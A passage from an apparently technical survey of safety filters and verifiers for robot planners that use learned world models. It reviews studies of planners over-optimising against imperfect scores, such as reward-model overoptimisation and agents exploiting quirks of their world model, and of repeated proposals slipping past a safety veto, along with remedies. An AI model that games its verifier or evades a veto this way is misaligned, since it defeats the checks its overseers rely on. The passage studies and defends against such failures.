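| Latent safety filter | 30% | 1% | 49% | 0% |
| The same with ensemble | 20% | 8% | 22% | 14% |

On a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded attempts at the block game Jenga in which the tower had collapsed. The failure rate was 82% with the ordinary filter and 8% with the ensemble. These replays measure how well a filter prevents known failures, but not how often it interrupts good play.

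The ensemble helps most when examples of failure are scarce. Another test with the car used 1,000 careful drives plus a varying number of random ones. With 10 random drives, balanced accuracy was 79% with the ordinary filter and 93% with the ensemble. With 500, both reached 97%.

Disagreement is a less reliable sign of error in long predictions. When Berger and colleagues started from unfamiliar states, their ensemble's disagreement was higher at first but soon fell to about the level seen from familiar states, even as the position error grew. A verifier should therefore keep the highest disagreement along the trajectory, as Seo and colleagues' minimum effectively does, because an average could hide an early peak. This would still miss some errors, since disagreement from familiar starting states stayed low throughout while errors accumulated.

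### Objects that vanish from the prediction

Even one unfamiliar object can spoil a prediction. In *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm move a toy green pepper from a cutting board to a pan. As in DreamSteer, a vision-language model judged the simulated outcomes of several plans, but it could also reject them all. The researchers later placed a cardboard box, a kettle and a pressure cooker in the scene, none of which appeared in the world model's 500 training recordings.

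Unfamiliar objects warped or disappeared in the predicted images. In one case, the cooker stood in the arm's way but vanished from the prediction, so the verifier accepted a plan that would hit it. The unfamiliar objects also made predictions about familiar ones less accurate. In another case, the world model showed the arm picking up the pepper with a plan that failed in reality.

Chen and colleagues used the distortion to find the objects that caused it. Their method, ReOI, first simulates a routine movement and uses GPT-4o to identify which objects have disappeared by the fifth predicted image. It removes those objects from the current camera image, fills in the background and simulates the candidate plans again. It then pastes the objects back into the predicted images at their original positions and depths. The gripper may now appear to pass through the cooker, but the verifier can detect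 this as a collision and reject the plan.

In only ten trials per method, ReOI raised the number of task successes from two to seven and reduced collisions from four to one. Another method, which rejected predictions that were too far from the training data, also had one collision but never completed the task.

The repair works only for objects that should stay still. If the arm has to push the kettle aside, pasting it back in its old position gives the wrong outcome. ReOI also depends on GPT-4o detecting the distortion, and it can't correct an object that keeps its shape in the prediction but moves incorrectly.

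### Adjusting to recent errors

The networks in an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer because they all learned from the same data. Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrated this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that entered a slippery area and traveled 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. The positions and steering actions were still familiar, so Seo and colleagues' ensemble showed almost no extra disagreement there, and the car hit an obstacle.

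Cao and Bansal's filter instead uses errors that it can measure while the robot is running. After each action, an encoder turns the new observation into a latent state, and the filter calculates how far this is from the state the world model predicted. It then allows for errors of a similar size in the next prediction, using a method called adaptive conformal inference. With their settings, the method works as follows:

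1. Choose a radius large enough to cover 80% of the errors recorded so far.
2. Carry out an action and measure the new prediction error.
3. If the error is larger than the radius, raise the 80% by 4 percentage points. If not, lower it by 1 point.
4. Add the error to the record and calculate the next radius.

Three misses in a row would raise the coverage from 80% to 92%, and the large new errors would also enter the record, so the radius would grow quickly. Four correct steps cancel out one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near one in five. In symbols, the update is

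$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the desired miss rate of 0.2, $\alpha_t$ is its adjusted value at step $t$, $\lambda$ is 0.05, and $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The radius covers a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past errors.

The filter then searches all latent states within that radius of the prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds. In the slippery area, the measured errors rose sharply, the lowest value fell, and the safe policy steered the car away in time. A cap on the radius stops the search from reaching states that make no physical sense. Until the filter has recorded enough errors, it sets the radius to the cap.

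Without the cap, the method guarantees that the miss rate over $T$ steps differs from 20% by at most $17/T$, even if conditions change. The rate could be as high as 37% after 100 steps and 21.7% after 1,000 steps, which take just over a minute at the robot's 15 actions a second. The guarantee covers only the average, so the misses could all come in the few seconds before an accident. With the cap, the guarantee is weaker and also requires the new run to resemble the calibration runs.

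In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model, for example by giving it old camera images, the arm completed the most tasks with their filter. With Seo and colleagues' filter, it had fewer failures but often stalled, because the ensemble's predictions kept disagreeing and the safe policy kept taking over.

Cao and Bansal also ran 480 trials with a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded throws, half of them failures, with four filters. When the camera images were about two thirds of a second old, their filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the next best. Their filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with about 18 for the others, but still left time to act.

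The main weakness of this approach is that it can respond only after observing an error. It can adjust to repeated small errors on a slippery floor, but if the first bad prediction leads to irreversible harm, the error is measured too late. The ensemble can give a warning before the action, so the two methods cover different cases and a builder could use both. Another weakness is that the error is measured as a distance between latent states. If the encoder leaves out a glass, the prediction and the observation can match perfectly even after the robot has broken the glass.

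### What the latent state leaves out

MuZero's hidden state could leave out an open gate, and the same problem can arise with any encoder $E$. If it gives two situations $x$ and $x'$ the same latent state, a verifier $r$ that reads only this state and the proposed action $a$ must treat them alike:

$$E(x) = E(x') \;\Rightarrow\; r(E(x), a) = r(E(x'), a)$$

If an action is safe in one situation and harmful in another, but the simulation predicts the same outcome for both, the verifier must either accept the harmful action or reject the safe one. A stricter threshold can only replace the first error with the second.

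Sometimes a simulated outcome is wrong because the observation lacks the information needed to predict it. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy gave a robot an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The robot had to avoid spilling rice, but an ordinary camera couldn't show whether the bottle held any. When the robot tilted a full bottle, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once in 50 trials.

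The researchers then made the camera-only filter about as safe as the one with touch sensing by setting each filter's threshold to allow about 12% of spills. To meet that target, the camera-only filter had to refuse any movement with a predicted spill risk of 2% or more, while the filter with touch sensing had to refuse only those with a predicted risk of 24% or more. Both filters allowed a spill in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter stopped the robot in 82% of trials and the filter with touch sensing in 40%.

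In another experiment, the robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. With only an ordinary camera, it failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it always succeeded. Kim and colleagues then trained a third model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. With this model, the robot needed no infrared camera while running, and it again lifted the pan every time. The model had learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but it still couldn't measure the temperature, so the robot often lifted the pan earlier than necessary.

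In other cases the camera image contains the information, but the encoder discards it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this in a simulated maze with a randomly placed block. The block appeared in the camera image but not in the ball's position and speed readings. They compared three ways to build the safety filter: a classifier that reads the planner's latent state, a world model trained on safety labels as well as its usual task, and a separate encoder trained only for safety.

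To compare the latent states, they grouped similar states and actions into cells. Suppose a filter makes one decision per cell and must accept no recorded hazard. It has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including all the safe actions in that cell. If cell $j$ contains $n_j$ safe actions and $m_j$ hazards, the share of safe actions it must refuse is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{j:\,m_j>0} n_j}{\sum_j n_j}$$

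A cell with 99 safe actions and one hazard therefore adds 99 refusals. The filters that Mootz and colleagues tested in use were less crude, since they could make different decisions within a cell and their thresholds let through about 2% of hazards.

| Source of the filter's latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block that the filter accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's encoder | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% |
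| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% |

All three filters met the overall limit on hazards, but the first missed 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. As with Robometer, a good overall figure hid a specific weakness. Most hazards in a maze come from the walls, which a filter can avoid by using the ball's position.

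Mootz and colleagues also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The filter with the separate encoder judged both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs, and the filter trained jointly with the world model did so in 10%.

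The separate encoder probably did best because it had no competing objective. The planner's encoder learns to make the next latent state predictable, which it can do without recording the block. Adding safety labels to that training changed little, perhaps because the original objective still dominated. However, the separate encoder also had a different network design and learned to predict braking time, which may explain some of its advantage.

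The same type of classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions even when it received the exact positions of the ball and block, so missing information doesn't explain all the refusals either. The separate encoder's advantage may therefore come partly from presenting the information in a form that a small classifier can use easily.

The difference in refusals strongly affected the planner. Without a filter, it reached 72% of the goals that the block didn't cut off, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. With the separate encoder, it still reached 72%, and collisions fell to about 7%. With the other two filters, collisions fell to 4% or less, but the planner reached only 39% and 32% of the goals.

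These results come from one maze and one world model, and the filter checked only one short action at a time. It used the real camera image, so errors in the world model couldn't affect its checks. To check later steps of a plan, a separate encoder would need predicted images or its own world model, and prediction errors would matter again.

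## Searching too hard against the score

A planner keeps the candidate plans with the best scores, whether they score well because they are good or because the verifier overrates them. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is to find one that the verifier badly overrates. Past some point, more search can lead to over-optimisation, where the score improves but the chosen plan gets worse.

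In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, Pham and Bera (2026) used the cross-entropy method to plan in Push-T, the block-pushing task. The search lowered a plan's predicted cost to 4.40, below the 4.75 of an expert's recorded actions. As the cost fell, the plan moved away from the expert's actions, and its largest action grew to 2.3 times the expert's largest. A plan that outscores an expert's with far larger actions is suspect, although a better score alone proves little because a planner can sometimes beat an expert.

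### A bound on the damage

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove a limit on how much wrong predictions can cost. For a plan $a$, let $\hat{J}(a)$ be the predicted cost and $J(a)$ the true cost. Let $g$ be the largest gap between the two among all the candidates. If the planner picks $\hat{a}$, the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and $a^*$ is the plan with the lowest true cost, then

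$$J(\hat{a}) - J(a^*) \le 2g$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. The chosen plan's true cost is at most $g$ above its predicted cost, so $J(\hat{a}) \le \hat{J}(\hat{a}) + g$.
2. The planner chose $\hat{a}$, so its predicted cost is no higher than that of the best plan, and $\hat{J}(\hat{a}) \le \hat{J}(a^*)$.
3. The best plan's predicted cost is at most $g$ above its true cost, so $\hat{J}(a^*) \le J(a^*) + g$.

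Joining the three gives $J(\hat{a}) \le J(a^*) + 2g$.

Suppose plan A has a true cost of 1.0 and a predicted cost of 2.0, while plan B has a true cost of 3.0 and a predicted cost of 1.9. The planner picks B, whose true cost is 2.0 higher than A's. The larger gap between true and predicted cost is 1.1, so the bound on the excess is 2.2.

The bound assumes that the planner returns its best-scored candidate. The cross-entropy method returns an average instead, so the bound grows by any difference between the average's predicted cost and the best candidate's.

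The same steps also give a tighter version that separates the two kinds of error:

$$J(\hat{a}) - J(a^*) \le \big[\hat{J}(a^*) - J(a^*)\big] + \big[J(\hat{a}) - \hat{J}(\hat{a})\big]$$

The first bracket is how much the model overestimates the best plan's cost (1.0 in the example). The second is how much it underestimates the chosen plan's cost (1.1). Only an underestimate can do harm at the chosen plan, because if the model had overestimated B's cost, the planner would have picked A.

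You, Zhang and colleagues conclude that only underestimates matter, which is slightly too strong. If the model had predicted A's cost correctly, the planner would have picked A despite the error about B. Overestimating a good plan's cost usually does less damage, though, because another plan that is nearly as good can take its place, but a single bad plan with a large enough underestimate can beat every good plan in the search. When the cost measures harm, that underestimate also produces a false accept.

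### Why average prediction error says little

Developers usually judge a world model by its average prediction error on recordings left out of training, but the bound depends on the largest gap among the plans the planner considers. If the planner visits some situations up to 50 times as often as they occur in the recordings, the model's average squared error during planning can be up to 50 times the reported figure. If the planner visits situations that the recordings never contain, the reported figure sets no limit on that error.

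You, Zhang and colleagues trained world models for Push-T from three random starting points. Their average prediction errors were similar, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but the planner's success with them ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all their runs on two tasks, average error had a rank correlation of only 0.02 with success, while accuracy on the situations that the planner reached had a correlation of 0.62. This evidence is modest because each setting had only three runs. Choosing a model by its accuracy on those situations also worked no better than choosing it by its success rate.

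Average error also includes mistakes that are the same for every plan. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, simulated many action sequences from the same starting state and split the error into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|e_j\|^2 = \|\bar{e}\|^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|e_j - \bar{e}\|^2$$

Here $e_j$ is the error for plan $j$, its predicted final latent state minus the actual one, and $\bar{e}$ is the average of these errors over all $K$ plans. The first part is the error that all the plans share, such as placing every outcome 5 centimetres too far left. The second part measures errors in the predicted differences between the plans' outcomes.

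The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of world model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences led to better choices than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error. Shared errors can also lead to bad choices, because moving every predicted outcome in the same direction can bring some closer to the goal than others. In a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part helped more on two tasks. All these corrections used the real outcomes, so they show where the errors are but don't provide a way to fix them.

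Min and colleagues also ranked 300 plans from the last round of a search with LeWorldModel, once by predicted outcome and once by real outcome. The top 30 plans in the two rankings had an average of 2.6 to 4.1 plans in common, depending on which of four tasks was tested. Two random lists of 30 would share three on average. Among these plans, the predictions were therefore little better than chance for finding those with the best real outcomes.

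### The optimizer's curse

Even a verifier whose errors average zero tends to overrate the plan it ranks first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions, where a company estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate.

Suppose that several plans have exactly the same true value, and that the verifier's errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The plan with the highest score is then simply the one with the luckiest error. The chance that all $n$ errors are below $x$ is $F(x)^n$, where $F(x)$ is the chance for a single error. If $f$ is the corresponding probability density, the average of the largest error is

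$$\int x \, n\, F(x)^{n-1} f(x)\, dx$$

This is about 1.5 standard deviations of the error for the best of 10 plans, 2.5 for the best of 100, and 3.2 for the best of 1,000.

The plans don't have to be equal. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof for any set of true values. Let $u$ stand for scores and $v$ for true values. If plan $i$ has the highest score and plan $j$ has the highest true value, then

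$$u_i - v_i \;\ge\; u_i - v_j \;\ge\; u_j - v_j$$

The first step holds because no plan has a higher true value than $j$, and the second holds because no plan has a higher score than $i$. If the verifier's errors average zero for each plan, the last difference averages zero, so the first difference averages at least zero.

A planner overrates its chosen plan less when the plans' true values differ more. If three plans' true values are spaced one standard deviation of the scoring error apart, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 standard deviations on average. With a spacing of two standard deviations, it picks the best one 92% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.21. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced much lower estimates of the overrating in the original paper. The overrating is close to its worst in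 the last rounds of a search, because the remaining plans are so similar.

Shared errors reduce the overrating too. Suppose a verifier is equally likely to rate each of two equal plans one point too high or one point too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one rating is too high, and the winner's score is half a point too high on average. If both errors always go in the same direction, the average overrating is zero.

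A planner that searches for the plan with the least predicted harm will tend to find one whose harm the verifier underestimates. If the plans are all equally harmful, choosing that one makes the outcome no worse. But the underestimate matters when someone compares the plan's score with a fixed limit, because a plan just inside the limit is more dangerous than it appears.

### When more search stops helping

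Whether a wider search leads to better plans depends mainly on how the errors behave at the extremes. Start with the simplest case, in which true values and errors both follow bell curves centred on zero and are independent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the expected true value of a plan with score $u$:

$$u \cdot \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}$$

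where $\sigma_V$ is the standard deviation of the true values and $\sigma_X$ that of the errors. If the two are equal, half of any improvement in the score is real. A wider search then keeps finding better plans, even though it also overrates them more.

A second verifier scores 999 plans in 1,000 exactly. It adds a random bonus of between 100 and 10,000 points to the remaining one, which is chosen at random. The table compares the two verifiers when the plans' true values have a standard deviation of 1.

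| Plans compared | Bell-curve errors: score of chosen plan | Bell-curve errors: true value | Rare huge errors: true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The second verifier is better when the planner compares 100 plans. With 10,000, the search almost certainly includes a plan with a bonus, and the chosen plan is no better on average than a random one. A builder who tested both verifiers only on small searches would pick the wrong one for large searches.

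*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this contrast. It assumes that errors are independent of true values, and considers only the plans that score above some threshold. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. If the errors have light enough tails and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of these plans grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed and have heavier tails than the true values, the average falls back to that of all plans, because an extreme score then most likely comes from an enormous error that is unrelated to the plan's quality.

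A common precaution is to penalise an agent for departing from its usual behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed errors can make this fail too. If an agent behaves as usual 99.9% of the time and otherwise picks a plan that the verifier overrates by 10,000 points, its average score rises by 10 points. The penalty is tiny if such plans already occurred occasionally.

They also examined two reward models, which are networks trained to score a language model's answers. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one set of tests was ambiguous. These results are reassuring about those two models, but they don't show that verifiers of imagined trajectories have light-tailed errors.

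Light tails are also not enough if the size of the error depends on the plan. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier is exact for very good and very bad plans but makes large errors, averaging zero, for plans with values between −1 and 1. Mediocre plans with large positive errors then get the highest scores, so an extreme search selects one of them. Planners often face a similar problem, because world models make larger errors on unusual plans.

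Gao and colleagues had measured a decline of this kind in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and searched for answers that the smaller ones rated highly. The large model's score first rose and then fell. When they chose the best of $n$ answers, the score followed the curve $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d = \sqrt{\ln n - (n-1)/n}$ and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the smaller model. They fitted the curve to results for at most 1,000 answers and correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger imitators and more training data gave better results. Independent, normally distributed noise could not have caused the fall, so Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those in the training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a similar curve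 fits training methods that use no separate reward model.

### Many chances to pass a veto

Search also weakens a veto, even if the planner never tries to get around it. Suppose that a verifier wrongly passes 1% of harmful plans and that its errors are independent. If the planner proposes 100 harmful plans, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

With 500 harmful plans, the chance is above 99%. To keep that chance below 1% over 100 harmful plans, the verifier must pass no more than about one in 10,000.

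In the earlier crowded-shelf example, a planner might consider 100 slightly different ways of reaching straight through the glasses. The veto has to reject them all. If it misses one, the planner will probably choose that one, because a direct reach has the highest predicted chance of success.

Some systems don't rank the plans that pass but simply let the agent try again until one does. The reliability of the result then depends on how many good plans the agent proposes. Suppose that 10% of its proposals are good, and that the verifier passes 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. The share of passing plans that are good is

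$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 91\%$$

If only 1% of the proposals are good, this falls to 48%. More attempts make it more likely that some plan will pass, but they don't change these percentages.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the same problem in language models that write computer programs and retry until their code passes a set of tests. The tests let some faulty programs through, which limits accuracy however many attempts the model makes. When the researchers counted the harm from faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

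The 63% figure assumes that the verifier's errors are independent, which is unlikely when the plans are similar. If the verifier's encoder leaves out the glasses, it may pass all 100 plans, and if it detects them well, it may reject all 100. For the same average error rate, this makes a false accept less likely in any one search, but the verifier offers no protection when its encoder misses something relevant. A planner can also find a false accept more often than independent guessing would if it uses each verdict to choose later plans. The cross-entropy method bases its next round on the plans that scored well, and SafePred gives the agent its reason for rejecting an action.

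### Plans that work only in the world model

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early example of a learned agent exploiting its world model. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom, using only a learned simulation of the game. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says such an agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network". At the setting with the least randomness, where the simulated monsters never fired, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent acting at random. Adding randomness made the simulation harder to exploit, and the best agent survived for 1,092 steps in the real game.

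*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often this happens within a single search. An adversarial example is an input optimised to fool a neural network, such as a pattern of coloured blocks that a classifier labels as a cat. The paper calls a plan adversarial if the world model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when carried out.

Their main example is Wall, a task of moving through a door between two rooms. They used DINO-WM, a world model that predicts future states as features of a pretrained image encoder. They planned with the cross-entropy method, using 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds. After every round, they carried out the current plan from the starting position.

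The success rate on the 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30. In a longer search, it fell to 28% after 60 rounds. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the first 30 rounds, while the true cost rose after round 11. With LeWorldModel, the success rate fell much less, from 68% to 64% when moving a cube and from 80% to 77% in TwoRoom.

The researchers then defined an adversarial rate as the share of problems that the final plan failed, among those the plan had solved after at least one round. The table shows this rate for all thirteen combinations they tested, and the final plan's success with and without the repair described below. MPPI is a planner that averages its candidates, giving more weight to those that score well.

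| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | Cross-entropy | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
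| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | Cross-entropy | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | Cross-entropy | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | Cross-entropy | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The adversarial rate probably overstates the damage, because a plan that succeeds by luck after one of the 30 rounds counts as a solution that the search later lost. With the cube, the rate was 16% for the cross-entropy method, but success fell only four percentage points from its peak. The fall from 56% to 39% on Wall is stronger evidence of damage, because it compares the same problems after two fixed rounds.

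The Wall result also has an unusual cause. In the training images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the position labels record only one. The world model learned both rates, so it predicted only half the true change in position for each action, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected labels raised success from 39% to 82% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. The model's prediction error on ordinary test data had looked normal, so the usual check would have missed the fault. Four of the seven worst combinations involve Wall, so it is hard to estimate how common the problem is elsewhere.

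### Why the failures are hard to detect

Tian and colleagues tried to separate the adversarial plans from the working ones before carrying them out. They evaluated each warning score by how often it ranked a failing plan above a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Warning score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
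| Best of several other measures of unfamiliarity | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Better of two scores based on the size of the actions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores use only the predicted trajectory, which the planner has optimised to look like a success. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans ended in a predicted state as close to the training data as a real image would be. This is a reason for caution about warning signals like those of Hansen and Wang, who tested theirs on recorded actions rather than on plans selected by a search.

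Limiting actions to the range seen in training raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%. It slightly reduced success on the other two tasks and left the adversarial rate with the cube at 16%. Most of those adversarial plans used ordinary actions in combinations that the model predicted badly.

### The round-trip check

Unlike an image, a plan includes the actions that should lead to its predicted states. Tian and colleagues therefore trained a small network to estimate the action connecting two consecutive latent states. The planner adds a penalty when a plan's actions don't match these estimates, for example when the plan calls for a large movement but its predicted states show a small one.

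Each predicted state in these world models comes after a block of five actions. Moving right and then up can lead to the same place as moving up and then right, so the two states don't reveal the separate actions. The network estimates only their sum. The penalty is

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\|f(\hat{s}_t, \hat{s}_{t+1}) - \Sigma(a_t)\big\|^2$$

where $f$ is the small network, $\hat{s}_t$ and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ are consecutive predicted states, $\Sigma(a_t)$ is the sum of the planned actions in block $t$, and $H$ is now the number of blocks. The planner minimises the predicted cost plus a weight times this penalty. It rescales the weight in every round so that the penalty keeps a steady influence on the ranking.

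The penalty only has to be larger for an overrated plan than for a good one, by enough that the good plan ranks higher. It can do this without identifying bad plans reliably.

The repair raised the success of all seven planners that had a high adversarial rate, and five of these gains were statistically significant. It did not require retraining the world model, and it increased planning time by 0.2% to 3.1%. On Wall, it worked better than stopping the search after the best round (56%) or penalising disagreement among an ensemble of world models (61%). An earlier version of the idea, which estimates each action separately, reached 64%.

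The check also made further search more useful. Without it, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans on Wall carried over to their true costs after ten rounds, but only 44% did after 20. With the check, 80% carried over after 20 rounds.

The check did not remove the problem, however. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search on Wall to 60 rounds, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%. The check is another learned score, and the planner searches for plans that satisfy it too. A model's prediction could also match the planned actions and still be wrong. For example, the check would not catch a prediction that a robot's arm moves as planned but passes through a vase.

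None of the six planners with a low adversarial rate improved significantly with the check, and some did worse. With JEPA-WM on Push-T, success fell from 67% to 52%. A builder should therefore measure the adversarial rate before adding the check. Tian and colleagues suggest that about 50 problems are enough, but the test requires carrying out many plans from the same starting point, including ones that fail. This is practical mainly in a simulator.

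Pham and Bera's planner uses a different second measure. It converts the predicted latent state into an explicit description, such as an object's position, and requires this to match the goal as well. Average success over four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%. The planner also used a different search method and started from a learned guess, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the second measure.

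### How much search is enough

Too little search can do as much harm as too much. Zhang and Li found that a wider search greatly improved single plans on Push-T. In a further test with the same total number of candidates, one long search succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes, while several shorter searches with replanning succeeded in 52, which suggests that wider search can help more than replanning on this task.

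*IMWM* (2026) reports that planners often failed even when the real simulator replaced the learned predictions, and it attributes these failures to limited search. But the planners still scored outcomes by latent distance, which can favour the wrong plan even when the predictions are exact, so the score may also have contributed to the failures.

The right amount of search varies widely by model and task. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller searches that performed about as well as the usual one. They ran both on the same episodes and counted how many successes the smaller search lost or gained. With LeWorldModel, the smaller search needed 80% of the usual number of candidates on Reacher but only 13% on the cube task. With INTACT, which starts its search from a learned guess, 3.3% was enough on Reacher, and success rose from 85% to 100%.

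These last results come from whole episodes with replanning, which can hide bad plans. On Wall, the cross-entropy method succeeded 88% of the time when it could make a second plan and stopped each search after ten rounds, compared with 39% when it made a single plan after 30 rounds. Replanning can't undo irreversible harm, so a builder who wants to prevent such harm should check how often single plans succeed.

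## Cautious scores and limited search

The round-trip check lowers the scores of plans whose actions don't match their predicted outcomes, but it misses other kinds of error. More general remedies lower the score of every uncertain plan, keep the planner close to ordinary plans, or put an upper limit on a plan's probability of harm. Each has a mathematical guarantee that holds only under a condition that is hard to check.

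### Averaging over several world models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, a planning agent with an ensemble of five world models. Each model is a neural network that learns from its own random resample of the recorded data. PETS simulates every candidate plan 20 times, spread across the five networks, and scores the plan by its average total reward.

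On four simulated control tasks, PETS needed fewer than 100 trials to match the final performance of PPO, a standard method that learns without a world model. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, it used 125 times less data than PPO. The ensemble did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart, although a single network that predicted a range of outcomes came close.

Averaging the networks' predictions reduces what a planner can gain from one network's mistake, but doesn't eliminate it. Pessimism also lowers a plan's score in proportion to its uncertainty. The table compares the two methods for three invented plans with true values of 10, 0 and 0. The spread is the standard deviation of the five predictions for each plan.

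| Plan | Five predictions | Average | Average minus spread | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Overrated by one network | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Overrated by all five | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A planner that ranks the first two plans by their average prediction picks the worthless one. Subtracting the spread of the predictions from the average, or using the lowest prediction instead, fixes this error. Neither method helps with the third plan, because the networks all make the same wrong prediction.

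### MOPO's penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, studied agents that learn only from recordings, so no new experience corrects the world model's errors. They replaced the predicted reward for each step with

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

where $u$ estimates how wrong the model's prediction is for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ is a weight.

The guarantee is easiest to see for whole plans. Let $\hat{R}(a)$ be a plan's predicted total reward, $R(a)$ its real total reward, and $U(a)$ its total penalty. Suppose that for every plan the penalty is at least as large as the error in the predicted reward. If the planner picks $\hat{a}$, the plan with the highest $\hat{R} - U$, then for any other plan $a$

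$$R(\hat{a}) \;\ge\; \hat{R}(\hat{a}) - U(\hat{a}) \;\ge\; \hat{R}(a) - U(a) \;\ge\; R(a) - 2U(a)$$

The first and last steps hold because the penalty is at least as large as the error, and the middle step holds because the planner chose $\hat{a}$. Yu and colleagues prove the same result for policies.

This improves on the bound in the previous section, which allowed a loss of up to twice the largest error among all the candidates. Here the bound on the loss depends only on the uncertainty of the comparison plan. If the model predicts one good plan's outcome accurately, large errors about other plans can't lead the planner to choose a much worse one. The penalised score is also a lower limit on the chosen plan's real reward, so a verifier can safely compare it with a threshold. For harm, the verifier instead adds the uncertainty to the predicted harm before applying a veto.

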